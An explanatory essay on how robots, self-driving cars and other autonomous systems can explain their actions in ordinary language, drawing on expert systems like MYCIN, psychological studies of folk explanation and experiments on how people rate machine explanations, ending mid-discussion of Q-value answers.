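# How robots and other autonomous systems can explain their actions in ordinary language

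## What it means for a robot to explain itself

Robots, self-driving cars and software agents act for long stretches without step-by-step instructions, and the people around them sometimes want to know why they acted as they did. Researchers who study self-explaining machines, a field often called "explainable agency", ask how such a system can answer in ordinary language and what makes an answer good. They draw on psychology and philosophy as well as engineering, because people already have settled habits for explaining one another's behaviour and apply them to machines.

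Take a delivery robot in a hospital. It carries medicine from the pharmacy to a ward, and two corridors lead there, a short one and a long one. This afternoon it takes the long one and arrives late. A nurse who has been waiting asks it why it went that way. An engineer could have built it to give any of these answers:

- "The long corridor had the higher Q-value."
- "My policy selected it."
- "Please see the manual."
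- "Someone was mopping the short corridor and I did not want to hit them."

The same robot could truthfully give the nurse any of the four explanations, but she would need to know some vocabulary to follow them.

### What is inside the robot

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own actions without being told each step. Examples include the delivery robot, a self-driving car, and a program that books travel for someone. The system's policy is the rule that determines its action in each situation. An engineer may write the policy by hand ("if a person blocks one corridor, take the other"), or the system may learn it by trial and error. A learned policy usually exists only as a very large set of numbers, which nobody can read as a sentence.

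A robot that learns by trial and error needs a score, called reward. Its designers might give it points for a delivery, take away a few for every minute on the way, and take away many more for bumping into somebody. A robot that counted only the next few points would wrongly choose the short corridor, which scores well until the robot bumps into somebody. At the junction, it therefore needs a Q-value for each corridor. A Q-value estimates the total future reward from taking a given action in a given situation, averaged over the ways things might go. The simplest policy is to choose the corridor with the larger Q-value. A planning program can also compute Q-values from a model of the building, without learning.

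The familiar words "goal" and "belief" also have technical senses. A goal is a state of affairs that the system's choices aim to bring about, in this case having the medicine on the ward. A belief is information about the world that the system stores and acts on, whether or not it is true. If the cleaner left the short corridor ten minutes ago but the robot's map still marks a person there, the robot has a false belief, and that belief still explains the detour. Using the words this way does not imply that the robot has an inner life.

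Some programs store their goals and beliefs explicitly. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent stores the information it treats as true, the goals it is to achieve and the plans it has adopted, and it acts by reasoning over those entries. A robot built this way could take its answer about the mopping almost directly from storage. A robot that runs on learned Q-values may have no entry for "cleaner" or "avoid hitting people", so something else has to supply the words. That could be a language model, a program that has learned from a vast quantity of text to continue a passage with likely words, but it can produce a fluent sentence about mopping whether or not anyone was mopping.

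### Who the explanation is for

Suppose the hospital complains and the manufacturer sends an engineer. She checks the logs, compares the two Q-values, reruns the afternoon in simulation without the cleaner, and perhaps finds that the robot stays too far from people. She has explained the robot's behaviour in one valid sense, but her analysis is for someone who can change the robot. The nurse, who cannot, wants to know whether something is wrong and whether the next delivery will also be late.

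Stange and Kopp, in *Towards Robots that Meet Users' Need for Explanation*, a 2023 review of their own and others' work, list helping developers to debug and increasing users' trust among the many reasons for building explanations, and they report that no single explanation suits every purpose. They add that lay users tend to treat a robot as a social partner, and that an explanation between social partners also affects how the listener regards the one explaining. An answer that correctly informs a nurse but leaves her convinced that the robot is obstructing her is only partly successful. The subject here is the answer that the system itself gives to the person its action affects.

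A robot can also make itself easier to understand by how it moves. It could slow down before the junction and swing early towards the long corridor, so that anyone watching can see where it is about to go. The nurse would then see the detour coming but still not know the reason for it. Or the robot can avoid the need to explain by doing what people expect. Stange and Kopp describe a system by Chakraborti and colleagues that models what the human expects the robot to do. The robot then either takes the expected path or takes a different one and explains the difference. In the hospital, the cleaner is in the expected path, so taking the detour and explaining it is the better choice.

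### From expert systems to explainable agency

People asked computers "why" questions long before robots worked in hospitals. In the 1970s a group at Stanford built MYCIN, an expert system that advised doctors on infectious diseases using rules collected from human specialists. Its ability to explain itself grew out of a debugging tool. Members of the project recall in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* that Edward Shortliffe added a command called RULE, which displayed the program's current rule in the programming language LISP. At the weekly meetings the group realised that showing the same rule in English would tell a doctor, at least partly, why the program was asking its current question.

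In 1973, the year the first journal article on MYCIN appeared, Gorry published an essay on an M.I.T. group's work on kidney disease. The essay greatly influenced the Stanford group. Gorry argued that a program for experts must explain the reasons for its actions in terms the physician can understand, and must identify the steps and facts it used so that the expert can correct them. A translated rule fell well short of this standard. Over the next two years, Randy Davis turned MYCIN's RULE command into WHY and added a second command, HOW.

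*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, a revised version of a 1977 paper, includes a sample consultation that shows how the WHY and HOW commands work. MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program replies that the answer will help determine the category of the organism. It lists what it has already established: the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped, and able to live with or without oxygen. It then gives the rule that if those facts hold and the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence, 0.8 on the program's scale of certainty, that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria. If the doctor types WHY again, the program gives the broader goal, which is to identify the organism. HOW shows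 where a fact came from. When the doctor asks how the program established the result of the staining test, it replies that the doctor supplied it at question 11.

The mechanism is simple. As it works, MYCIN builds what Scott and colleagues call a history tree. Each node is a goal, stored with the question the program asked or the rules it tried, and whether each rule succeeded. MYCIN answers WHY by reading up the tree and HOW by reading down it. The rules are written in a language of 60 basic elements, each of which has an English phrase with blanks for the program to fill in. The reply to WHY already has much the same form as the answer about the mopping, since it names something the program is trying to find out and some things it takes to be true. It also cites the rule that prompted the question.

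In a series of seminars in 1979 and 1980, the group studied MYCIN's inadequate replies to find out what had gone wrong. MYCIN could cite a rule but had no knowledge of why the rule held, so its explanations didn't help students understand the reasoning. It also didn't keep track of the dialogue, so users had to restate the subject in every question. And it misinterpreted questions. The group found that some simple questions could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew and what had been said before. The nurse's "why" is similarly ambiguous, since she may be asking about the corridor or about the delay. Despite these weaknesses, doctors wanted explanations. When the group surveyed 200 physicians almost ten years after the first work, good explanations ranked as the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation system. The survey is evidence of what doctors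 thought they wanted, but it doesn't show whether the explanations improved their decisions.

MYCIN asked questions and gave advice, but it didn't have to move around. A robot acts over a period of time, in a building that changes while it moves, and people often question it after it has finished. In *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017) set out what answering would then require. They had in mind a machine that receives instructions, carries them out with little or no conversation, and afterwards reports and takes questions, as a military robot might at a debriefing. They expected this to be far harder than explaining single choices as they arise.

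On their account, such an agent must be able to explain its planning. The hospital robot would have to say which routes it considered, what it expected of each and why it preferred the one it chose. It must also report what it did, in as much detail as the listener wants, from "I delivered the medicine" down to each door and turn. If the cleaner appeared only after the robot had set off, the robot must explain how events departed from the plan and how it adapted. If asked, it must also discuss what it would have done had the corridor been clear. It must put all of this in terms of beliefs, goals and activities that people find familiar, whatever format it uses internally.

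To explain its actions, an agent needs an episodic memory that records, at the time, the options it weighed, the values it gave them and the surprises that made it change course. The record must use concepts that people would recognise, and the agent must be able to find the relevant part when somebody asks. This extends the idea of MYCIN's history tree to a journey.

Langley and colleagues made a proposal and reported no experiment. They knew of no system that met all four requirements, although simulated military agents by Johnson (1994) and by van Lent and colleagues (2004) had recorded their decisions, given reasons on request and answered "what if" questions. They conceded that an agent might have all the required abilities and still explain itself badly, so they wanted people to rate how clear its answers were and how much they trusted it. They also wanted a more objective test of whether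 people could predict what the agent would do in new situations after talking to it.

In *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, Langley (2019) says that a system has explainable agency if it can provide, on request, the reasons for its activities. A self-driving car, for example, should be able to answer that it took a route because the route had few lights and stop signs and was still reasonably short. He argued that an explanation must give genuine insight into why the agent acted, so a plausible story composed afterwards does not count, and opaque policies learned from large training sets "will not suffice". This choice of definition excludes a hospital robot with an opaque learned policy, even if the robot can describe its actions fluently.

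### Robots and driverless cars in daily use

One example in the 2017 paper is a passenger whose self-driving car takes an unfamiliar turn. Few people had been in that position then. In September 2026, the taxi company Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California, or roughly 357,000 a week, according to data from the state regulator that Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

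Hospital robots are also already in use. In *BayCare Expands Autonomous Hospital Delivery with New Relay Robots* (2026), Relay Robotics announced two more robots that carry specimens, pharmacy orders and supplies through hospital hallways without human intervention. Diligent Robotics (2026) began rolling out a new version of its robot Moxi in August, after five years of operations in more than 25 hospitals. The company's founder, Andrea Thomaz, said the earlier version often had to move conservatively around people, doors and carts, which is the kind of behaviour that makes a nurse ask why. The new version uses a model that learns from the whole fleet's experience. These are company announcements, so they are better evidence that the robots are in use than that they work well. If a robot's behaviour changes as the fleet learns, staff cannot learn its habits once and rely on them from then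 on.

It is less certain how often people will ask robots for explanations. In one of Stange and Kopp's studies, participants hesitated to ask a robot for explanations even though the experimenters had instructed them to.

A rider who asks a self-driving car to explain itself may be talking to a program that does not drive the car. Waymo's new Ojai vehicles have a conversational assistant, Google's Gemini, which riders can ask about the journey or the history of a monument they are passing. The assistant operates independently of the driving system and has no access to real-time driving data, according to Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026). Draft instructions for the assistant, which Jane Manchun Wong posted online before its release, directed it not to explain or comment on specific driving events, as Dataconomy reported in *Waymo robotaxis may get Gemini AI in-car assistant*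 (2025). Waymo may have changed those instructions since, but the restriction makes sense. Without the driving data, the assistant could only guess why the car braked, and a rider could not easily tell that guess from an explanation based on the data.

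## The kinds of reason people give for actions and expect from robots

When the nurse asks why the robot took the long corridor, she already has a rough idea of what an answer would look like, because she has heard and given such answers since childhood. Psychologists have studied these everyday answers closely, mostly by collecting and sorting people's explanations of each other's behaviour. The robot's designers could start from that work, provided people apply the same habits of explanation to machines.

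### How people explain one another

The psychologist Bertram Malle starts from the difference between what people do on purpose and what happens to them. Malle (1997) reports in *People's Folk Theory of Behavior* that people call an action intentional when five conditions hold: the person wants an outcome, believes the action will bring it about, intends to act, has the skill to carry it out, and is aware of doing it. Earlier theories tended to leave out skill. Participants judged that someone had intentionally flipped a penny onto heads only if there was evidence that he had learned how to do it. If he intended heads and got it by luck, they did not say he had done it intentionally.

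This distinction almost completely determines which kind of explanation people give. Malle asked one group of students to rate how intentional each of 20 behaviours was, and another group to explain them. The ratings predicted whether the second group would give causes or reasons, with a correlation of 0.93. He then took two ambiguous behaviours, one of them driving above the speed limit, and attached either a cause or a reason to each. People judged the same behaviour intentional when they read a reason and unintentional when they read a cause. A robot's wording would therefore affect whether people think it acted on purpose. If a robot bumps into a trolley and says its wheel slipped, the listener would take the collision for an accident. If it says the trolley was in the way, she would think it hit the trolley deliberately, which is more worrying.

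*F.EX A Coding Scheme for Folk Explanations of Behavior* (Malle, 2000) gives the rules researchers use to sort such explanations. The hospital examples below follow its categories.

| Kind of explanation | What the speaker cites | What the robot might answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | What brought about something unintended | "I bumped the trolley because my wheel slipped." |
| Reason: desire | What the agent wanted | "I took the long corridor to avoid hitting anyone." |
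| Reason: belief | What the agent took to be true | "I took the long corridor because someone was mopping the short one." |
| Reason: valuing | What the agent liked or disliked | "I took the long corridor because I like wide corridors." |
| Background of reasons | What led the agent to have its reasons | "I took the long corridor because my makers trained me in crowded buildings." |
| Enabling factor | What made success possible | "I still got here because my battery was full." |

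Unlike a desire, a valuing such as enjoying skiing cannot be fulfilled, and unlike a belief, it cannot be true or false. Of the three, a valuing sounds oddest coming from a delivery robot. People cite enabling factors to answer a slightly different question, "how was that possible?", when they already assume that the agent meant to act.

A reason is harder to distinguish from its background. If someone explains that Kim did not vote because she is lazy, people understand that her laziness led to whatever reasons she did have, not that she thought "I am lazy, so I shouldn't vote." Malle's test is to add "and that was her reason for choosing to do it" and see whether the sentence still makes sense. "Someone was mopping, and that was the robot's reason for choosing the long corridor" makes sense. The sentence about training in crowded buildings does not make sense with this addition, although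 the training may well have contributed to the detour.

According to *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* (Malle, Knobe and Nelson, 2007), every reason rests on two assumptions. The first is that the agent was aware of the reason. It makes no sense to say that Anne invited Ben to dinner because he had helped paint her room, but that she had no idea he had helped. The second is that the reason makes the action sensible, in that the agent wanted an outcome, believed the action would lead to it, and so intended the action. For example, a robot has the goal of getting medicine to the ward without a collision and has information that the long corridor is clear and the short one is not, so it takes the long one. A speaker can usually mention only the goal or only the information, because the listener infers the other.

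A person who is "aware of the reason" has it in mind, or something like that. To check for the closest equivalent in a robot, we can test whether it had the information when it chose and whether the information affected the choice.

The nurse's question is also typical of what people ask about. Malle and Joshua Knobe went through three twentieth-century novels and students' daily records of their thoughts, and found that when people wondered about someone else's behaviour, it was intentional behaviour 67% of the time. When people wondered about their own behaviour, it was mostly about things they had not intended. If people treat robots as they treat other people, most of their questions will be about the robot's choices, and few of the answers will be in a log of its faults.

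### Treating a machine as an agent

All this is useful to robot builders mainly because people may explain a robot's actions by its beliefs and goals, rather than only by physical causes, as they would explain a landslide. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of why they might. *The Intentional Stance* (1987) distinguishes several ways of predicting what a thing will do. An engineer can work from its physical make-up, tracing currents and forces. She can also work from its design, predicting that an alarm clock set for seven will ring at seven because alarm clocks are designed to ring at the set time. Or she can take the intentional stance and treat the thing as a rational agent. She works out what it ought to believe, given where it is and what it has been able to detect, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. Then she predicts that it will do whatever would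 serve those wants if those beliefs were true.

Chess programs are the usual example. Nobody could predict a good program's next move from its circuits, and few people could do it from its code, but a decent player can often guess the move by assuming that the program wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen. This method takes little effort and works well as long as the machine is working properly. When a robot stops because its wheel has jammed, a nurse can't explain the stop by the robot's goals and has to consider the wheel.

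Maartje de Graaf and Malle applied this to explanation in a 2017 paper, *How People Explain Action (and Autonomous Intelligent Systems Should Too)*. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of what the social sciences know about explanation, gives the core of the argument: people assign human-like traits to artificial agents, so they will expect explanations in the framework they use for human behaviour. Thellman and de Graaf, in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, later restated the recommendation that follows from it. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

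1. People treat autonomous machines as agents that act intentionally.
2. People explain intentional actions by reasons, in the language of beliefs and desires.
3. So people explain what these machines do in that language too.
4. So people expect the machines to explain themselves in that language, and designers should build them to do it.

Malle's studies of human behaviour make the claim that people explain intentional actions by giving reasons about as well supported as any of its kind in psychology. The claims about machines need separate evidence. The recommendation to designers also assumes that meeting people's expectations benefits them, which may not be true when a widespread expectation rests on a mistake about the machine.

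De Graaf and Malle compared explanations of robot and human behaviour in a 2019 paper, *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences*. In *The Intentional Stance toward Robots*, Thellman and de Graaf cite it and Thellman et al. (2017) as evidence that people spontaneously use the same explanatory tools for robots as for humans, which supports applying findings about human explanations to robots. Taking the intentional stance may also affect how people interact with a robot. Thellman et al. describe an experiment by Wiese and colleagues (2012) in which people were more inclined to engage in joint attention with a robot, roughly attending to the same thing as it did, when they treated it as an intentional system.

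Thellman and de Graaf argue that robots need two abilities to explain themselves as people do. They must distinguish their intentional actions from their accidents, and they must give reasons for the actions and causes for the accidents. A robot that could only give reasons would have to invent one for an accident such as bumping a trolley.

### How people explain a self-driving car

The largest body of detailed evidence concerns cars. For *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) made 14 short animations of traffic seen from above, each with one blue car. In one, the blue car slows for a right turn because a building blocks its view, then stops for pedestrians at a crossing. In another, it brakes sharply when a ball rolls out from behind a truck, followed by a child.

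In the first of two studies, 54 people each watched seven animations. The researchers told them where the blue car was going. They told half of the participants throughout that it was a "self-driving car" and the other half only that it was a "car". For each animation, participants answered four prompts in their own words:

- a descriptive prompt, to describe what the blue car did
- a purpose prompt, to explain why it took these actions over others to reach its goal
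- a mechanism prompt, to explain how things in the scene influenced it
- a counterfactual prompt, to describe changes to the scene that would make it act differently

People sometimes mentioned purposes even when nobody had asked for them. Of 361 plain descriptions, 138 (38%) contained wording that suggests a goal, such as "in order to" or "to let". This figure is probably a little high, because the most common of these phrases was "wait to", which people might use to describe a car waiting for pedestrians to cross without thinking much about its aims. Raters later judged that 73% of the answers to the other three prompts combined at least two kinds of explanation.

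For the second study, Gyevnar and colleagues recruited 382 new people to rate those answers, except the plain descriptions, and excluded 26 who failed attention checks. Each person watched one animation and rated 13 explanations of it on five-point scales. They rated how much each explanation concerned the car's goals, desires or intentions, how much it concerned other road users or the road and traffic laws, and whether it was satisfying, complete and detailed enough. The last three ratings were so strongly correlated that the researchers averaged them into one quality score.

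Raters scored answers to the purpose and mechanism prompts higher for quality than answers to the counterfactual prompt. The differences in the statistical model were reliable but small, at 0.09 for purpose (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.13) and 0.10 for mechanism (0.05 to 0.14). For trust, meaning whether the explanation helped the rater judge when to trust the car, both advantages were only 0.04, and the interval for purpose included zero.

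Asking writers for a purpose, then, did no better than asking them what had influenced the car. The stronger evidence for purposes comes from the raters' perceptions. Whatever the prompt, the more a rater thought an explanation concerned the car's goals, desires or intentions, the higher she rated it. Gyevnar and colleagues removed one factor at a time from their model of the quality ratings. The model fit worse without perceived purpose (AIC 14,262, where lower is better) than without mentions of the road and traffic laws (14,139) or of other road users (14,108). Perceived purpose was also the best predictor of trust.

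But the same person gave both ratings. Someone who liked an explanation may have been more inclined to see a purpose in it, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that varied only the purpose. The examples also suggest that the effort put into writing an explanation greatly affected its rating. For the car at the crossing, an answer about obeying traffic laws and keeping pedestrians safe averaged 4.8 out of 5, while "It just followed the directions", written for the same purpose prompt, averaged 2.06.

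It is more surprising that counterfactuals did poorly. In earlier work by Celar and Byrne, people looked at a simple program that decided whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. They were more satisfied with "if the person had drunk 3 units, they would be below the limit" than with an account of what had put the person over. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that a car in traffic is complicated enough for people to treat it as an agent, so they want to hear its reasons. The wording of the counterfactual prompt may also explain the result. It asked people to change the scene so that the car would do something else, not to explain what the car had done, so their answers may have seemed irrelevant. A counterfactual can also express a purpose, as in "if the car had not stopped, it would have hit the pedestrians", but the prompt steered people towards counterfactuals in which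 the pedestrians are absent and the car drives on.

Explanations written about a "self-driving car" and about a "car" did not differ detectably in their quality ratings (p = 0.44) or in how much purpose raters found in them (p = 0.4). The Bayes factor was 0.02 in both comparisons, so the data were about 50 times more probable if the label had no effect. This is good evidence that people write about driverless and ordinary cars in the same way. It is weaker evidence that listeners accept purposes from a machine as readily as from a human driver, because only the writers saw different labels; the questions to the raters always called the car "self-driving".

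All the participants lived in the United States, and nearly all had a driving licence. Gyevnar and colleagues accept that people might prefer other kinds of explanation in a field they know less well, such as warehouse management. The researchers did not test whether the explanations people liked helped them predict what the car would do next.

### Whether a human-like body changes the expected answer

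Perhaps people expect reasons from a robot because it looks like a person, and would accept a more mechanical explanation from a machine that doesn't. Kopecka and Such (2025) tested this in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, using pictures of three robots. Toyota's Human Support Robot, which has a single arm with a gripper, scores 9.85 out of 100 for human likeness in a public database of robots. Nao, a small humanoid, scores 45.92. Nadine, built to resemble a real woman, scores 96.95, the highest in the database.

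Kopecka and Such recruited 180 people in the United Kingdom, 60 for each robot, and told all of them that the robot worked autonomously and helped with household chores. Each person then saw 10 actions, drawn at random from a list of 26, and wrote the explanation they would expect the robot to give. Kopecka and Such sorted the 1,800 explanations by whether they referred to mental capacities (thinking, wanting, perceiving, feeling or choosing). Explanations that referred to instructions, sensors, a regular schedule or the robot's programming counted as non-human. The programming category came from de Graaf and Malle's 2019 paper.

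Mental capacities appeared in 64% of the explanations people expected from the Toyota robot, 72% of those expected from Nao and 74% of those expected from Nadine. The correlation between human likeness and such explanations was weak (0.176, p = 0.018). Kopecka and Such describe the study as exploratory and did not correct for their many comparisons, so the trend would benefit from replication. The high percentage for the Toyota robot is harder to dismiss. The robot looks like an appliance with an arm, but most of the explanations people expected from it were the kind they give for one another.

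They used a broad definition of "mental", though. They classified "The fridge was empty" as perception, because a robot that gives this answer must have some way of finding out about the fridge. In Malle's scheme, it would be a belief stated without the word "believe". Someone could write that answer without supposing that the robot had any inner life, and the instructions had already described a robot that acts on its own and explains itself. The finding is best read as evidence of the form of answer people expect.

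People were more likely to expect the Toyota robot, which was less human, to mention scanning or using a sensor. They were also more likely to expect a less human-looking robot to reply that the user had asked it to do the chore. Programming came up about equally often for all three robots. Kopecka and Such point out that they asked what people expect, which may differ from what people would prefer or find most useful.

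### The goal or the belief

When a robot should give a reason, it has to choose which part of its reasoning to state. "To avoid hitting anyone" and "because someone was mopping" belong to the same reasoning, and giving both every time would become tiresome.

People give different kinds of reasons for their own actions than for other people's. Malle and colleagues asked 139 students to recall the last time they had tried to explain their own behaviour and the last time they had tried to explain somebody else's. When the students gave reasons for their own intentional actions, they cited an average of 0.90 beliefs and 0.56 desires per action. For other people's actions, they cited 0.32 beliefs and 0.74 desires. An onlooker can often work out a desire from the action and general knowledge of how people live, but often only the person acting knows what they believed about their circumstances,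 options and the likely results.

A robot that explains itself is in the same position as a person explaining their own actions. The nurse knows that the robot is bringing medicine and can assume that it is supposed to avoid running people over. She cannot see the short corridor from the ward, so she does not know the robot's belief about the mopping. If the robot had turned round in an empty corridor and gone back the way it came, she would not have known its goal.

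This may also partly explain why raters in the traffic experiment liked explanations that gave a purpose. Gyevnar and colleagues told the writers, but not the raters, where the blue car was going, so an explanation that gave the purpose often gave the raters new information. The researchers did not vary what the raters knew, so this is only a plausible reading.

The wording of a belief also matters. In the study by Malle and colleagues, students explaining their own actions mostly left out phrases such as "I thought" and stated the belief as fact ("because the plants were dry"), while students explaining other people's actions mostly included them ("because she thought the plants were dry"). Including the phrase puts some distance between the speaker and the belief and hints that it may be false. A robot whose map is ten minutes old could therefore tell a nurse "I had information that someone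 was mopping the short corridor" rather than "Someone was mopping the short corridor". Both give the same reason, but the second commits the robot to a claim that the nurse may find to be wrong.

People also check one another's reasons. Malle imagines Anne telling Ben that she went to the kitchen to get water for his plants. If Ben doubts her, he can object that she has never cared about his plants, that the plants are not dry, or that it is four in the morning. These checks work only because Anne's reasons have to fit everything else he knows. Otherwise, people normally give a person the last word on her own reasons because she should know them. They may treat a robot that talks in the first person the same way, whether or not it deserves it.

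### Whether a robot has beliefs to report

A sceptic can accept all these findings and still object that a robot has no beliefs, so explanations that cite its beliefs are false no matter how much people like them. Whether the objection is right depends on what someone means by "the robot believed that someone was mopping".

Someone who says that a robot believes a corridor is occupied may have no theory about whether robots have beliefs. Gyevnar and colleagues note that people complain that "the car doesn't want to start today" without holding any theory about the desires of cars. Used this way, belief talk is shorthand for a pattern in what the robot does, and we can judge it by whether it leads to good predictions. A person who supposes that the robot believes the corridor is occupied will expect it to keep away until it gets new information, and will usually be right.

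An engineer may mean more definitely that the robot's map contained an entry marking a person in the short corridor, and that this entry changed the route. She can look for the entry, delete it and run the journey again. If the robot still takes the long way round, the explanation was wrong. This claim is true or false whatever one thinks about minds. If a robot runs on learned numbers and has no such entry, the shorthand might still predict its behaviour well, but nothing would support the claim about stored information.

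A philosopher may mean that the robot has a mind, that it understands what mopping is or that it has conscious experience, but explaining the detour requires none of these. Datteri (2025) argues in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots* that, on Dennett's view, two people who attribute the same mental states to a robot will make the same predictions and give the same explanations, other things being equal, even if only one of them thinks the states are real. A nurse who is sure that the robot has a mind and a colleague who finds the idea absurd will both expect it to use the short corridor once it registers that the cleaner has left.

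What ordinary people think they are attributing is a separate, empirical question. Datteri quotes Thellman and Ziemke's claim that people tend to explain robots by mental states "without reflecting on the reality of those states". The household study fits this claim. Only four of its 1,888 coded pieces of explanation referred to a feeling, so people were not simply attributing a human inner life to the robot. Kopecka and Such contrast their results with a study by Martini and colleagues, in which people were asked directly whether robots had mental capacities and said yes only once a robot looked human enough. It seems that many people will say that a robot with a gripper wants or knows things, but hesitate if asked whether they mean it.

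Even so, explaining a robot's behaviour by its beliefs can mislead people when they attribute beliefs that the robot does not have. In an online experiment by Thellman and de Graaf, 155 people watched a video of a man trying to trick Pepper, a humanoid robot, by moving a ball from under a blue cup to under a red one while Pepper looked away. Of these participants, 19% attributed Pepper's behaviour to a belief that the man was deceiving it. That is a belief about another mind, but Thellman and de Graaf argue that robots mostly act on beliefs about objects and have no working model of what people think. The participants who attributed this belief to Pepper were also less willing to accept its unfair offers in a negotiation task, so the mistake may have affected how they dealt with it.

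People can similarly misjudge what the robot perceives. The nurse might assume that it had read the "wet floor" sign, when it had only detected an obstacle about a metre high. The accurate answer for that robot would be "There was something in the way", even though "someone was mopping" would be more impressive.

Designers could also exploit explanations that attribute wants and intentions to a machine. Gyevnar and colleagues warn that after an accident, explaining a car's actions this way could draw attention away from the people who designed it.

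## Why "it maximised my reward" fails as an answer

The explanation "I took the long corridor because it maximised my reward" is almost useless to the nurse, and for some machines it is false. An engineer who distrusts all talk of a robot's beliefs could still have the robot give it, because it reports what the robot computed and attributes no mind to it. For a robot that compares Q-values at the junction, the explanation is close to true.

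### The arithmetic behind the detour

Engineers call learning by trial and error from reward "reinforcement learning". At each step $t$ the robot receives a reward $r_t$, which may be negative, and the task ends at step $T$. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey of the method's uses in physics, gives the usual formula for the total reward from step $t$ onwards:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{T-t-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

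The factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes distant rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a point that arrives ten steps later is worth about 0.35 now. At $\gamma = 1$ every point counts in full, and the example below uses this value for simplicity.

For a robot that follows a policy $\pi$, the Q-value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ is the average of this total:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a,\ \text{then follow } \pi\,\right]$$

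where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average, with each outcome weighted by its probability.

Suppose the hospital robot earns 10 points for a delivery and loses 1 point for every minute and 20 for a collision. It still delivers the medicine if it bumps into somebody on the way. With the cleaner at work, the short corridor takes 2 minutes and carries a 20% risk of a collision, while the long one takes 5 minutes and carries a 1% risk. The two Q-values are:

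- short corridor: 10 − 2 − (0.20 × 20) = 4.0
- long corridor: 10 − 5 − (0.01 × 20) = 4.8

So the robot takes the long corridor.

Strictly speaking, the robot maximised its average reward, not its reward on this particular afternoon. On four afternoons out of five, it would get through the short corridor without touching anyone and earn 8 points, whereas the long corridor earns 5 at best. The robot therefore probably earned less this afternoon than it would have in the short corridor. It chose the long corridor because occasional collisions lower the short corridor's average.

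### An answer that fits every action

A robot that always takes the action with the highest Q-value can truthfully say "it maximised my expected reward" about everything it does. The robot could have given the nurse the same answer if it had taken the short corridor or waited by the lift for an hour.

The answer "it maximised my reward" would be as true of many other machines as of the hospital robot. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* states the reward hypothesis, which holds that reinforcement learning applies whenever designers can express the task as maximising a total reward. Such tasks include playing chess, landing a rocket and vacuuming a carpet.

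"My policy selected it" conveys even less, since a machine that picks its actions at random also has a policy. "Please see the manual" at least directs the nurse to some information, but a manual describes what the robot does in general. To work out which of the manual's rules applied this afternoon, she would need to know what the robot had detected in the short corridor, which is what she was asking.

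The answer "it maximised my reward" does rule some things out. Robots that are still learning sometimes take a random action to see what happens, and robots also get stuck and break down. From this answer, the nurse can conclude that none of this happened and that the robot chose to take the corridor. People can similarly say "because I wanted to" about anything they do on purpose, and they mostly say it to end a conversation.

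### What the total leaves out

Suppose that on the next afternoon nobody is mopping, but porters have parked a row of empty beds in the short corridor. The robot could squeeze past with no risk of hitting anyone, but this would take 6 minutes, so the short corridor is worth 4.0 again.

| Route | Delivery | Time | Collision risk | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short corridor, cleaner at work | +10 | −2 | −4.0 | 4.0 |
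| Short corridor, jammed with beds | +10 | −6 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Long corridor, either afternoon | +10 | −5 | −0.2 | 4.8 |

The robot takes the long corridor on both afternoons, and the totals are the same, but its reasons differ. It gives up three minutes to avoid hitting someone when the cleaner is there, and takes the quicker route when the beds are there. Even an engineer who knew the scoring rules couldn't tell from "4.8 against 4.0" which reason applied.

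The totals also mean little by themselves. If the designers doubled every score, the robot would behave as before but report 9.6 against 8.0. If they gave 20 points for a delivery instead of 10, it would report 14.8 against 14.0 and still take the long corridor.

The answer also leaves out the goal, which the nurse knows but a visitor might not.

When an answer contains a fact, the listener can correct the robot if the fact is wrong. Gorry wanted doctors to be able to correct medical programs in this way. If the robot's map still shows a cleaner who has left, and the true risk is 1%, the short corridor is worth 10 − 2 − 0.2 = 7.8, and the robot has chosen the wrong route. A nurse who hears "someone was mopping the short corridor" can reply that the cleaner has gone, but "4.8 against 4.0" gives her nothing to correct, although the 4.0 is wrong by almost four points. An engineer with the logs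 could trace the error to the map, but perhaps not until days later.

### How people rate a Q-value as an answer

In *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (2022), Cruz, Young and colleagues compared Q-value answers with answers about the chance of success. They recruited 228 people through an online marketplace for small paid tasks and kept the 183 who spent at least five minutes on the survey. Participants saw a robot crossing a grid-shaped island, a simulated robot finding its way through rooms to a table, a robot arm sorting objects by colour, and a video of a real Nao robot.

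In each of eight situations, the robot acted and was then asked why it had done that or why it had not done something else. The kind of answer each participant saw was chosen at random. In one situation, the robot replied either "I moved to the right because it has a Q-value of 0.621" or that moving right had an 89.7% probability of reaching the table. Participants rated how useful the answer was from 0 to 10.

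The 84 non-experts, who rated their knowledge of machine learning from 0 to 2 out of 10, gave the Q-value answers an average of 1.94 and the probability answers 7.56. The 22 people who rated their knowledge at 8 or more gave the Q-value answers 7.33 and the probability answers 8.36.

One of the methods that Cruz and colleagues used computes the percentage straight from the Q-value:

$$\hat{P}_s \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\log_{10}\frac{Q(s,a)}{R^T} + 1$$

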